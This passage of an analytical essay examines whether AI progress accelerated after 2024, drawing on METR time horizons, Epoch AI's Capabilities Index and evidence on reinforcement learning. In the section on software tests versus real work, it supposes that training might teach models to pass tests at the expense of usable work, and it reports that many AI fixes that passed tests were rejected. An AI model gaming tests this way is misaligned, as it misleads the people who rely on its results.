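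Starting from one hour, the time horizon would reach about 11 hours after two years of seven-month doublings. With four-month doublings it would reach 64 hours, about six times as long. The seven-month trend would take three and a half years to reach 64 hours.

### How firm is the break?

The new suite includes only 11 models that set a record when they came out, so the trend since 2024 depends on fewer than 11 models. METR's three starting dates also give quite different rates, and a forecaster could get a dramatic number by picking the latest date.

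A trend that starts in 2024 can also mislead because horizons barely grew between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, from about 3.5 to 5 minutes. A line that starts at the end of that lull will be steep even if models are only catching up with the old trend. But models have gone well past the old trend, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, they would have reached a little under two hours by February 2026, or about three hours starting from the old suite's higher estimate of 5.4 minutes.

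The shape of the faster growth is harder to determine. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the data from the new suite. All four fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts differed widely. METR rejects curves that level off because it has seen no slowdown. It defends its exponential trend because that trend fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. But that comparison stops just before most of the fast growth, so it cannot settle whether growth changed speed once or is still accelerating. Epoch AI's tests of the same series favour a separate, faster trend for reasoning models.

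Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. If so, a claim that progress has sped up depends on the scale used.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, but that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore nearly do the 30-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

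If that distorted METR's chart, growth in 2024 would look too fast, because the best models were crossing that range at the time. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from all of its results, and these scores line up almost perfectly with the logarithm of METR's horizons, because METR fits a single smooth curve to tasks of every length, which smooths over the flat patch. Their results undermine the human-time labels on the weaker models but not the growth in ability, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

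Errors in the human times matter even less for the trend. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. But if every task took half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

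ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this in more detail. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested because METR has not published the data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical tester. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

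### The ceiling at 16 hours

The most recent measurements are the least reliable. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. Estimating a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. Once a model passes most of these long tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate falls below half, and the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the fitted curve.

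That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range, compared with about fourfold for GPT-4. The chart's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview also understates the released model, for a reason unrelated to the ceiling. Barry, a METR researcher, has pointed out that METR tested an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete, which was notably less capable than the model Anthropic launched on 7 April. In May, METR had no horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

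METR responded by building longer tasks, which led to the November update. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that this would be difficult. Human time tracks difficulty for AI in tasks of up to a day or so, but that relationship may not hold for tasks of a week. If week-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will jump without much gain in ability, as they can between 2 and 30 minutes. Also, the longer the task, the fewer people METR can afford to time. For now, the estimated horizon of a work week is good evidence that horizons have passed 16 hours, but weaker evidence of how far they have passed it.

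### Statistical choices

In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry tried many alternatives to METR's method of calculating time horizons. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the upper limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and so the most sensitive to the choice of method.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
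|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Tasks that METR has kept private only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The first change, which gave the model a better record on very short tasks, oddly lowered its horizon by a quarter. Under a logistic curve, failure on a trivial task is nearly impossible, so when such failures happen, the fit flattens the whole curve to allow for them. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Other curve shapes that avoid this problem lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

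Noise in the task lengths also inflates the top of the scale. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated them. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. He gauged the effect on the horizon by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise. The method is rough, and he could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

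Horizon estimates also depend on which tasks are included. METR has published about 15% of its tasks and asked developers not to train on them. Excluding these tasks changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of the RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded half the time or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

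shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, raises a related concern, that a developer could inflate its horizon by accident. The old suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, which was where the leading models of 2025 stood, and their topics were public. A company that trained heavily on similar problems could gain a lot from a few extra passes. Barry's check on the private tasks answers part of this, because it rules out a large effect from published solutions for most models. It does not rule out training on the same kinds of task.

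The speed-up remains after these corrections, although nearly all of them lower the latest horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months later. A twelve-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every 3.2 months, the private-task figure every 4.0 months and the lowest figure in the table every 4.7 months. On the seven-month trend, its horizon would have been about three hours. The doubling time would be seven months only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were at the top of its interval and Claude Opus 4.6's were at the bottom. That is unlikely, because METR tested both on the same tasks, and an error in the tasks would tend to move both horizons the same way.

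Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. His best-performing alternative to METR's statistical model gives every AI model the same slope. It predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's model did, and Nguyen and Fithian used it as the starting point for their own.

### The scaffold around the model

Models perform better with better tools, so some of the growth in horizons could come from METR's own software. METR could check this when it moved from Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old suite under both.

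GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and Claude Opus 4.5's changed by less than 10%. All of these differences fall inside METR's intervals, but the two older OpenAI models did significantly better under Vivaria, so the move to Inspect may have made the trend a little steeper. On the new suite, the three models that METR ran under both Vivaria and Inspect scored almost the same under each.

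Even the largest shift, about a third, is small compared with growth of more than a hundredfold between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison does not cover agents that other companies have built for their own models. METR partly addresses this by using practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model from options that include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### Software tests and real work

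The largest doubt is how well the tasks represent paid work. They are self-contained software problems with clear instructions, the kind that suits reinforcement learning. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Vincent Cheng measured time horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and other programming tests. They found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes that were doubling every two to six months, so METR's own suite was not an outlier. However, answers in all of those fields are easy to check. On video understanding, METR found that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for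 a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Time horizons, and especially trends in them, mean little for such tasks.

Even within software, code that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, includes a March 2026 experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs from open-source projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests. If the same were true of METR's tasks, a model at its 50% horizon would produce usable work about one time in four. METR adds that the agents might do better with more careful setup or with human feedback, which programmers normally get.

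A constant discount of this kind would lower every model's usefulness but not the rate at which usefulness grows. The speed-up would be misleading only if the share of usable work fell as scores rose, for instance because training taught models to pass tests at the expense of everything else. The SWE-bench experiment estimates that share but not how it changed over time, so it cannot show whether the share fell.

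The November update was METR's first attempt to include judgement in the suite. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the best recent models as borderline above the bar on the evaluation task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. OpenAI also reported that week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

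These results show limits to what the time horizon measures, but not whether progress on judgement has also sped up. A rating that moved from "clearly below" to "borderline" in a year is hard to convert into a doubling time, and nobody has comparable results from 2023. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

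## Did composite capability indices speed up as well?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, it was still rising by about 14 a year. An index of mathematics benchmarks also sped up, but one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not. The faster growth in ECI fits METR's finding that time horizons now double roughly every four months instead of every seven. The two results are only partly independent, because both measures rely on the kinds of task that developers train on and that benchmark writers have favoured since 2024.

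### How the ECI puts models on one scale

No single benchmark can track AI for many years. Almost every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026, and every leading model now gets nearly full marks on the popular tests of 2023. The ECI therefore combines 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, results from models tested on several benchmarks show how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded it.

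The method adapts item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score, between 0 and 1, C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. The slope, α, determines how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities close to D. When C equals D, p is 1/2. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D.

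ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. GPT-5's ECI is 150, which is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, so the expected score is 72%. On WeirdML it is 0.37, so the expected score is 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

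Inverting the formula converts a benchmark score into an estimate of capability. Suppose a new model gets 80% on ARC-AGI and 60% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score implies an ECI of 152.0, and the WeirdML score implies 150.5. If chance had lowered each score by five percentage points, the ARC-AGI estimate would fall by 1.4 points and the WeirdML estimate by 2.6. A steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI therefore measures models near its own difficulty more precisely. It gives almost no information about models far above or below that level, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

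Scores from models tested on several benchmarks put easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second. The model is 13.9 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the second's, so the second is about 28 points harder. We can then compare a 2023 model tested only on the first with a 2026 model tested only on the second.

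Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the whole table of scores. The calculation uses no information about release dates, training compute or developers, so it does not assume a trend over time.

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index so that each model now gets a range of plausible scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. It also lets Epoch AI estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another, such as a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

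Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out a weakness in the new version at the top of the scale. The formula can never produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, recording it as 99% instead would lower the implied capability by 11 points. A model's other scores dampen the effect, but the strongest models have the most near-perfect scores.

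### What a point is worth

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every α. Epoch AI therefore had to choose the scale's zero and unit, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the absolute slope of a trend has no meaning, but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress.

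That comparison works only if a point represents the same advance at every level. Epoch AI says that, in theory, moving from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as moving from 140 to 150. The logistic curve treats these gains as equal by assumption, so on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%.

Using a different S-shaped curve for all the benchmarks would shift individual scores but probably not change the overall upward trend. It would be a bigger problem if hard benchmarks followed a differently shaped curve from easy ones. The top of the scale would then be stretched or compressed relative to the bottom, and steady progress could appear to speed up or slow down.

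### The April 2024 break

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis covered 149 models released over four years, 17 of which set a record when they came out. To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines joined at a single date and tried 5,000 possible dates. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024, and the frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 a year after it.

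Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared them on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for extra parameters. The two-line model scored better on both, with odds of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. Epoch AI then randomly resampled the frontier points 2,000 times. The two-line model scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%, which is good but not overwhelming evidence for a break.

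The size and date of the break are uncertain too. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI has acknowledged that its method looks for one sudden change, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. The December analysis did not test a smooth exponential curve.

Part of the break comes from slow progress just before it. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later, a gain of about 7 points. Almost a year after that, Claude 3 Opus became the next model to take the lead, by less than one point. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July, no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months.

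As in METR's series, models rose above their earlier trend after the lull. If the frontier had kept its pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it would have reached about 145 by November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month.

Reasoning models may not explain the speed-up, because OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and a few weeks after the end of its interval. The estimate may be too early because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the lines could match the higher level only by bending earlier. Alternatively, progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived.

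### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study allowed for a jump and tested more measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and a WeirdML index, each covering several years of models.

Epoch AI built the mathematics index from results on individual questions. These came from MATH Level 5 (hard school-competition problems), FrontierMath (problems up to research level), practice papers for the American AIME contest, and the MathArena site. Epoch fitted the same kind of formula as for the ECI, but with a difficulty and a slope for each question.

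WeirdML scores needed adjusting because a model can get some answers right by guessing and cannot reach 100% on some problems. If guessing would give 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% counts as 50% because it is halfway between them.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
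| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with an optional break | one line, or two joined at a date | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
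| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with what came next. It then added one data point at a time, refitting and forecasting again at each step, through the rest of the record.

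The score for each round was the root mean square error. If a curve predicted 135 and 137 for two models that scored 136 and 140, the errors would be 1 and 3, and the root mean square error would be the square root of (1 + 9)/2, or about 2.2. Epoch AI calculated this over several forecasting periods but decided in advance to use six months as its main test. A shorter period would hardly test a forecast, and a longer one would leave too little data.

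It also checked whether its choice of models affected the results. One version used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more turned the frontier into a daily series. One of these had the score rise evenly between records, so that a company could not appear to be improving faster just because it released models more often. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

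The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate, or whether progress sped up once or was still speeding up.

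Epoch AI tested how secure the ranking was by dropping one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series. It listed a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI says this is a rough check, and it cannot correct for hindsight. The researchers already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done well, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have included a reasoning split among the candidate curves. The evidence for the steeper line comes mostly from models released in 2025 and early 2026, since estimating a slope takes at least two points.

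On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Because the record is short, testing could start only in January 2025. A modest break could have gone undetected, but a doubling of pace like the one in the ECI would be harder to miss.

### Did only reasoning models speed up?

Epoch AI repeated the split on the ECI with data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models, starting with GPT-4. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

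Gains among the non-reasoning models sped up, which the separate lines don't show. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of about 1.3 points a year. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 10 points in less than eleven months, or about 11 a year. The straight line through all ten models averages the two periods.

These scores are uncertain by several points, especially GPT-4's, whose 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. But nine of the ten models set their records after January 2024, and the rise continued through Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini and GPT-4.5. The best non-reasoning models were therefore already improving quickly before September 2024, which supports the April date in Epoch AI's first analysis. Reasoning models added a jump and sustained the faster pace, but they probably did not start it.

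Epoch AI warns against reading the split as a clean experiment. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, spent more inference compute and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI also counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the fast line describes the whole frontier from March 2025, including any improvements unrelated to reasoning.

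The pace was uneven in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points when it was released on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by 1 September, when the reasoning line had reached about 165. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. Epoch AI's line implied about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The latest record is therefore at the top of the expected range, though Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point.

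Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes another widely quoted composite, the Intelligence Index. It is a weighted average of scores on a small set of tests, which the company has replaced several times. Unlike the ECI, it does not estimate how hard each test is, so a model's score falls when harder tests replace easier ones. Scores from different versions are not on the same scale, which makes the index a poor way to check whether the trend changed in 2024.

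### Is the agreement independent confirmation?

The ECI and the time horizon agree closely. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. For example, GPT-4 and o3 are 21 points apart on the ECI, and their horizons on METR's original suite were 5.4 and 91 minutes, about four doublings apart. At 5 points per doubling, gains of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year correspond to doubling times of seven and four months, almost the same as METR's own figures.

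The match is less impressive than it looks, because the conversion rate comes from many of the same models. The match shows that the two measures space those models out similarly, but not that the spacing is right. The ECI's speed-up was also more than twice as large as the one Epoch AI found in the time horizon and came six months earlier.

The two measures use separate data. The ECI launched without METR's tasks, and it covers science questions, puzzles and general knowledge as well as code. METR runs agents on long tasks and ties its scale to human working time, which the ECI does not use. An error in METR's human timings or scaffold would not affect the ECI. Selective reporting of benchmark scores by developers could distort the ECI but not METR's results, and Epoch AI limits it by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. The agreement is unlikely to come from both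 organisations making the same clerical or statistical mistake.

The METR and Epoch AI analyses share a contributor, though. Alexander Barry checked METR's statistical choices and also worked on Epoch AI's April study, and he announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that he would manage the ECI from May 2026. He considers the evidence for a speed-up "pretty conclusive". His judgement is well informed but not independent of this work.

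A stronger objection is that both measures could have the same bias, since both rely on the coding and mathematics that developers train models on directly.

The gains would still be real, since a model that solves harder programming problems because it has practised programming has improved at programming. The exception is a model that has learned the quirks of a particular test, and METR's private tasks give some protection against this. The ECI has less protection because many of its benchmarks are public. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that developers can optimise for them, making their models appear more capable than they are. The objection mainly limits how far the result generalises, and the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML supports the objection on this point.

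The choice of benchmarks could make the ECI speed up even if no skill improved any faster. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, meaning that the best models still get a fair share of the answers wrong. The tests it adds therefore tend to separate the current models. By early July 2026, it had added nine benchmarks to its tracking in one month and another 13 after that, with seven of the latest feeding into the ECI. Many of the tests that appeared from 2024 onwards measure mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at.

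A change in the mix of benchmarks could make an index rise faster even if models kept improving at the same pace. Suppose models have two skills, recall, which improves steadily by 5 points a year, and reasoning, which improves steadily by 15. An index that is 80% recall would rise by 7 points a year. If new tests made it 80% reasoning, it would rise by 13, nearly double the pace, which is roughly the change seen in the ECI. Nobody sets such weights by hand in the ECI, but a statistical fit with one capability score per model will follow whatever skill most of the informative benchmarks measure.

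Benchmarks released since 2024 have steeper fitted slopes than older ones, by about half on average. Newer tests may match the strengths of newer models more closely, or reasoning models may really have pulled ahead on a broad range of hard tasks. Either would produce steeper slopes, so we cannot tell from the slopes which explanation is right.

METR's suite could have a similar seam between its short and long tasks. The shortest are mostly single actions, while the longer ones, largely from HCAST, require many actions in a row. Small gains on single steps add up over a long task, so a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time, but one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it 60% of the time. The best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones around 2024. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply than METR's single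 curve allows, the measured trend would bend upwards at that point even if progress were steady, around the same time as the ECI and for a similar reason.

METR gives every recent model the same tasks, so the mix of tasks cannot have shifted with newer models as the ECI's could. The human-time labels probably didn't cause the bend, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores don't depend on them and still rose in line with METR's horizons. But those scores come from the same tasks, so they don't rule out a bias in the tasks.

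The mathematics index partly answers the objection because it covers one subject throughout, so a shift from general knowledge to mathematics cannot explain its speed-up. But it joins an older, easier test to newer, harder ones, and the harder questions may suit reasoning models. WeirdML avoids the problem of a changing mix because its format is fixed, and it shows no speed-up. We would expect that result if the objection were right, and equally if training had produced a real speed-up in mathematics and ordinary programming but not in WeirdML's setting of five attempts and no outside tools.

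A stronger test would score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, then check whether the change in slope remains. This is hard to do well because models have largely mastered the older benchmarks, which therefore can't show which models are more capable. Another test would refit the index with several curve shapes and check whether the change in slope remains.

The objection barely weakens the claim that progress continued through the pretraining slowdown. The models of late 2025 beat those of early 2024 on nearly every hard test in the index, and no choice of scale can reverse that order. A claim that progress sped up needs more evidence, because it compares the size of gains at different points on the scale. In mathematics and coding, two sets of data support faster progress, and the main doubt is how much faster. For AI ability in general, the agreement between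 the ECI and the time horizon is much weaker evidence, because the same tilt towards reasoning tasks could have affected both in the same year.

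## What raised scores while pretraining loss stood still?

Most of the gains came from reinforcement learning (RL) and the long chains of thought that it trained models to use well. OpenAI's models gained more than 20 points on a capability index between May 2024 and April 2025, while the loss of their underlying pretrained models hardly changed. Among open-weight models, about half of the progress from early 2025 to mid-2026 came without any fall in loss. Outsiders can therefore separate the contribution of pretraining from that of everything else fairly well, but they have much less evidence for dividing up the rest.

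### Same loss, different ability

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the values.

| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
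| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in pretraining loss and by 22 points on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's ECI gives the two reasoning models nearly the same scores as Anthropic's index does, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

A gain of 22 ECI points would raise the expected score from 25% to 75% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty midway between GPT-4o and o3. The gain also fits METR's time horizons, which doubled 4.6 times between the two models, since 22 points would be 4.4 doublings at 5 points per doubling.

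GPT-4.5 shows roughly how much a much larger pretraining run raised scores in the same period. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3, although its loss was clearly lower than either's. Some of its lead over GPT-4o probably came from nine months of better post-training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's practical objection that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

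The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. That is a gain of 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, about the pace Epoch AI found for the whole frontier after April 2024.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is probably right, but o3 also writes far more before it answers, can use tools, and came out eleven months later, which gave OpenAI time to find better data and methods.

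### How practice adds ability that loss does not record

In RL, the model attempts each training problem many times, and a program scores the attempts. The training algorithm then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. Developers use the word "environment" for a task together with its setting and scoring program. Anthropic says it has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网科技.

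Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem about twice in 100 attempts. Training it on those two successes makes similar solutions more likely. After enough rounds of this, the model may solve most such problems, even though nobody has shown it a worked answer.

Attempts in which the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, so RL reinforces those habits and the chains of thought get longer. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually clean example, R1-Zero, which it made by training its pretrained V3 model with RL alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

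None of this affects the published loss of a reasoning model, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on the pretrained model, before RL begins. overfeed.news also lists a remark from OpenAI's announcement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. The test text is finished code, and the model cannot write out its reasoning before predicting each token.

Even a loss measured after RL would show little of the gain, because loss is an average over every token and success often depends on a few. For example, a model might write a 1,000-token program with five decisive choices, giving the right choice a probability of 0.2 each time. It would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts. If training raised each probability to 0.8, it would succeed about one time in three, but the average loss over the whole program would fall by only 0.007, a quarter of the difference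 in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Loss does track how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for this, and OpenAI has published a comparison of its models' pretraining losses with the time horizons they reach without written reasoning. If the pattern holds for 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models barely improved at what they could do without it, and nearly all of the gain depended on written reasoning. This is also a sensible reading of Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness what pretraining provides. GPT-4o's pretrained model could support far more ability than GPT-4o displayed.

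### RL compute started small

If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, scaling RL compute tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Scaling it tenfold again brings RL level with pretraining and raises the total by about 80%. A forecaster tracking only total training compute would see little change during the first step, when capabilities might be improving quickly.

The few public figures suggest that RL did start small. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on the compute that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million or so it spent on V3's own training run. Six months later, xAI used nearly as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4. The companies had very different budgets, and R1's figure leaves out the experiments behind it, so the comparison shows the range over which RL could grow but doesn't trace any one company's path.

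When OpenAI announced o3, it wrote that RL had followed the same trend as GPT pretraining, with more compute giving better performance, and that the company had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training was probably improving performance more than pretraining for the same compute, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) adds that returns on extra pretraining seemed to have fallen.

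If RL caused the speed-up, each company's scores should have started rising faster when that company scaled up RL, rather than all at the same time. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that this is roughly what happened. The frontier accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's scores did, pulling ahead of its rivals'. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until a year later, in late 2025, when they began rising about twice as fast.

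A switch to new benchmarks at a single date would have affected both companies at the same time, so the staggered timing counts against that explanation. The timing is weaker evidence for RL, because Anthropic has not said when it scaled up RL, and nostalgebraist infers the date from the scores. The late-2025 change could also be explained by AI coding agents having begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

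### Inference compute: Ord and Redwood

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord argues that much of the apparent progress in training came from letting models use more compute for each answer. His first reason is that a model learns little from each RL attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the whole attempt passed. Ord describes the shift to RL as a substitute for a pretraining boom that had ended, something he says the companies played down.

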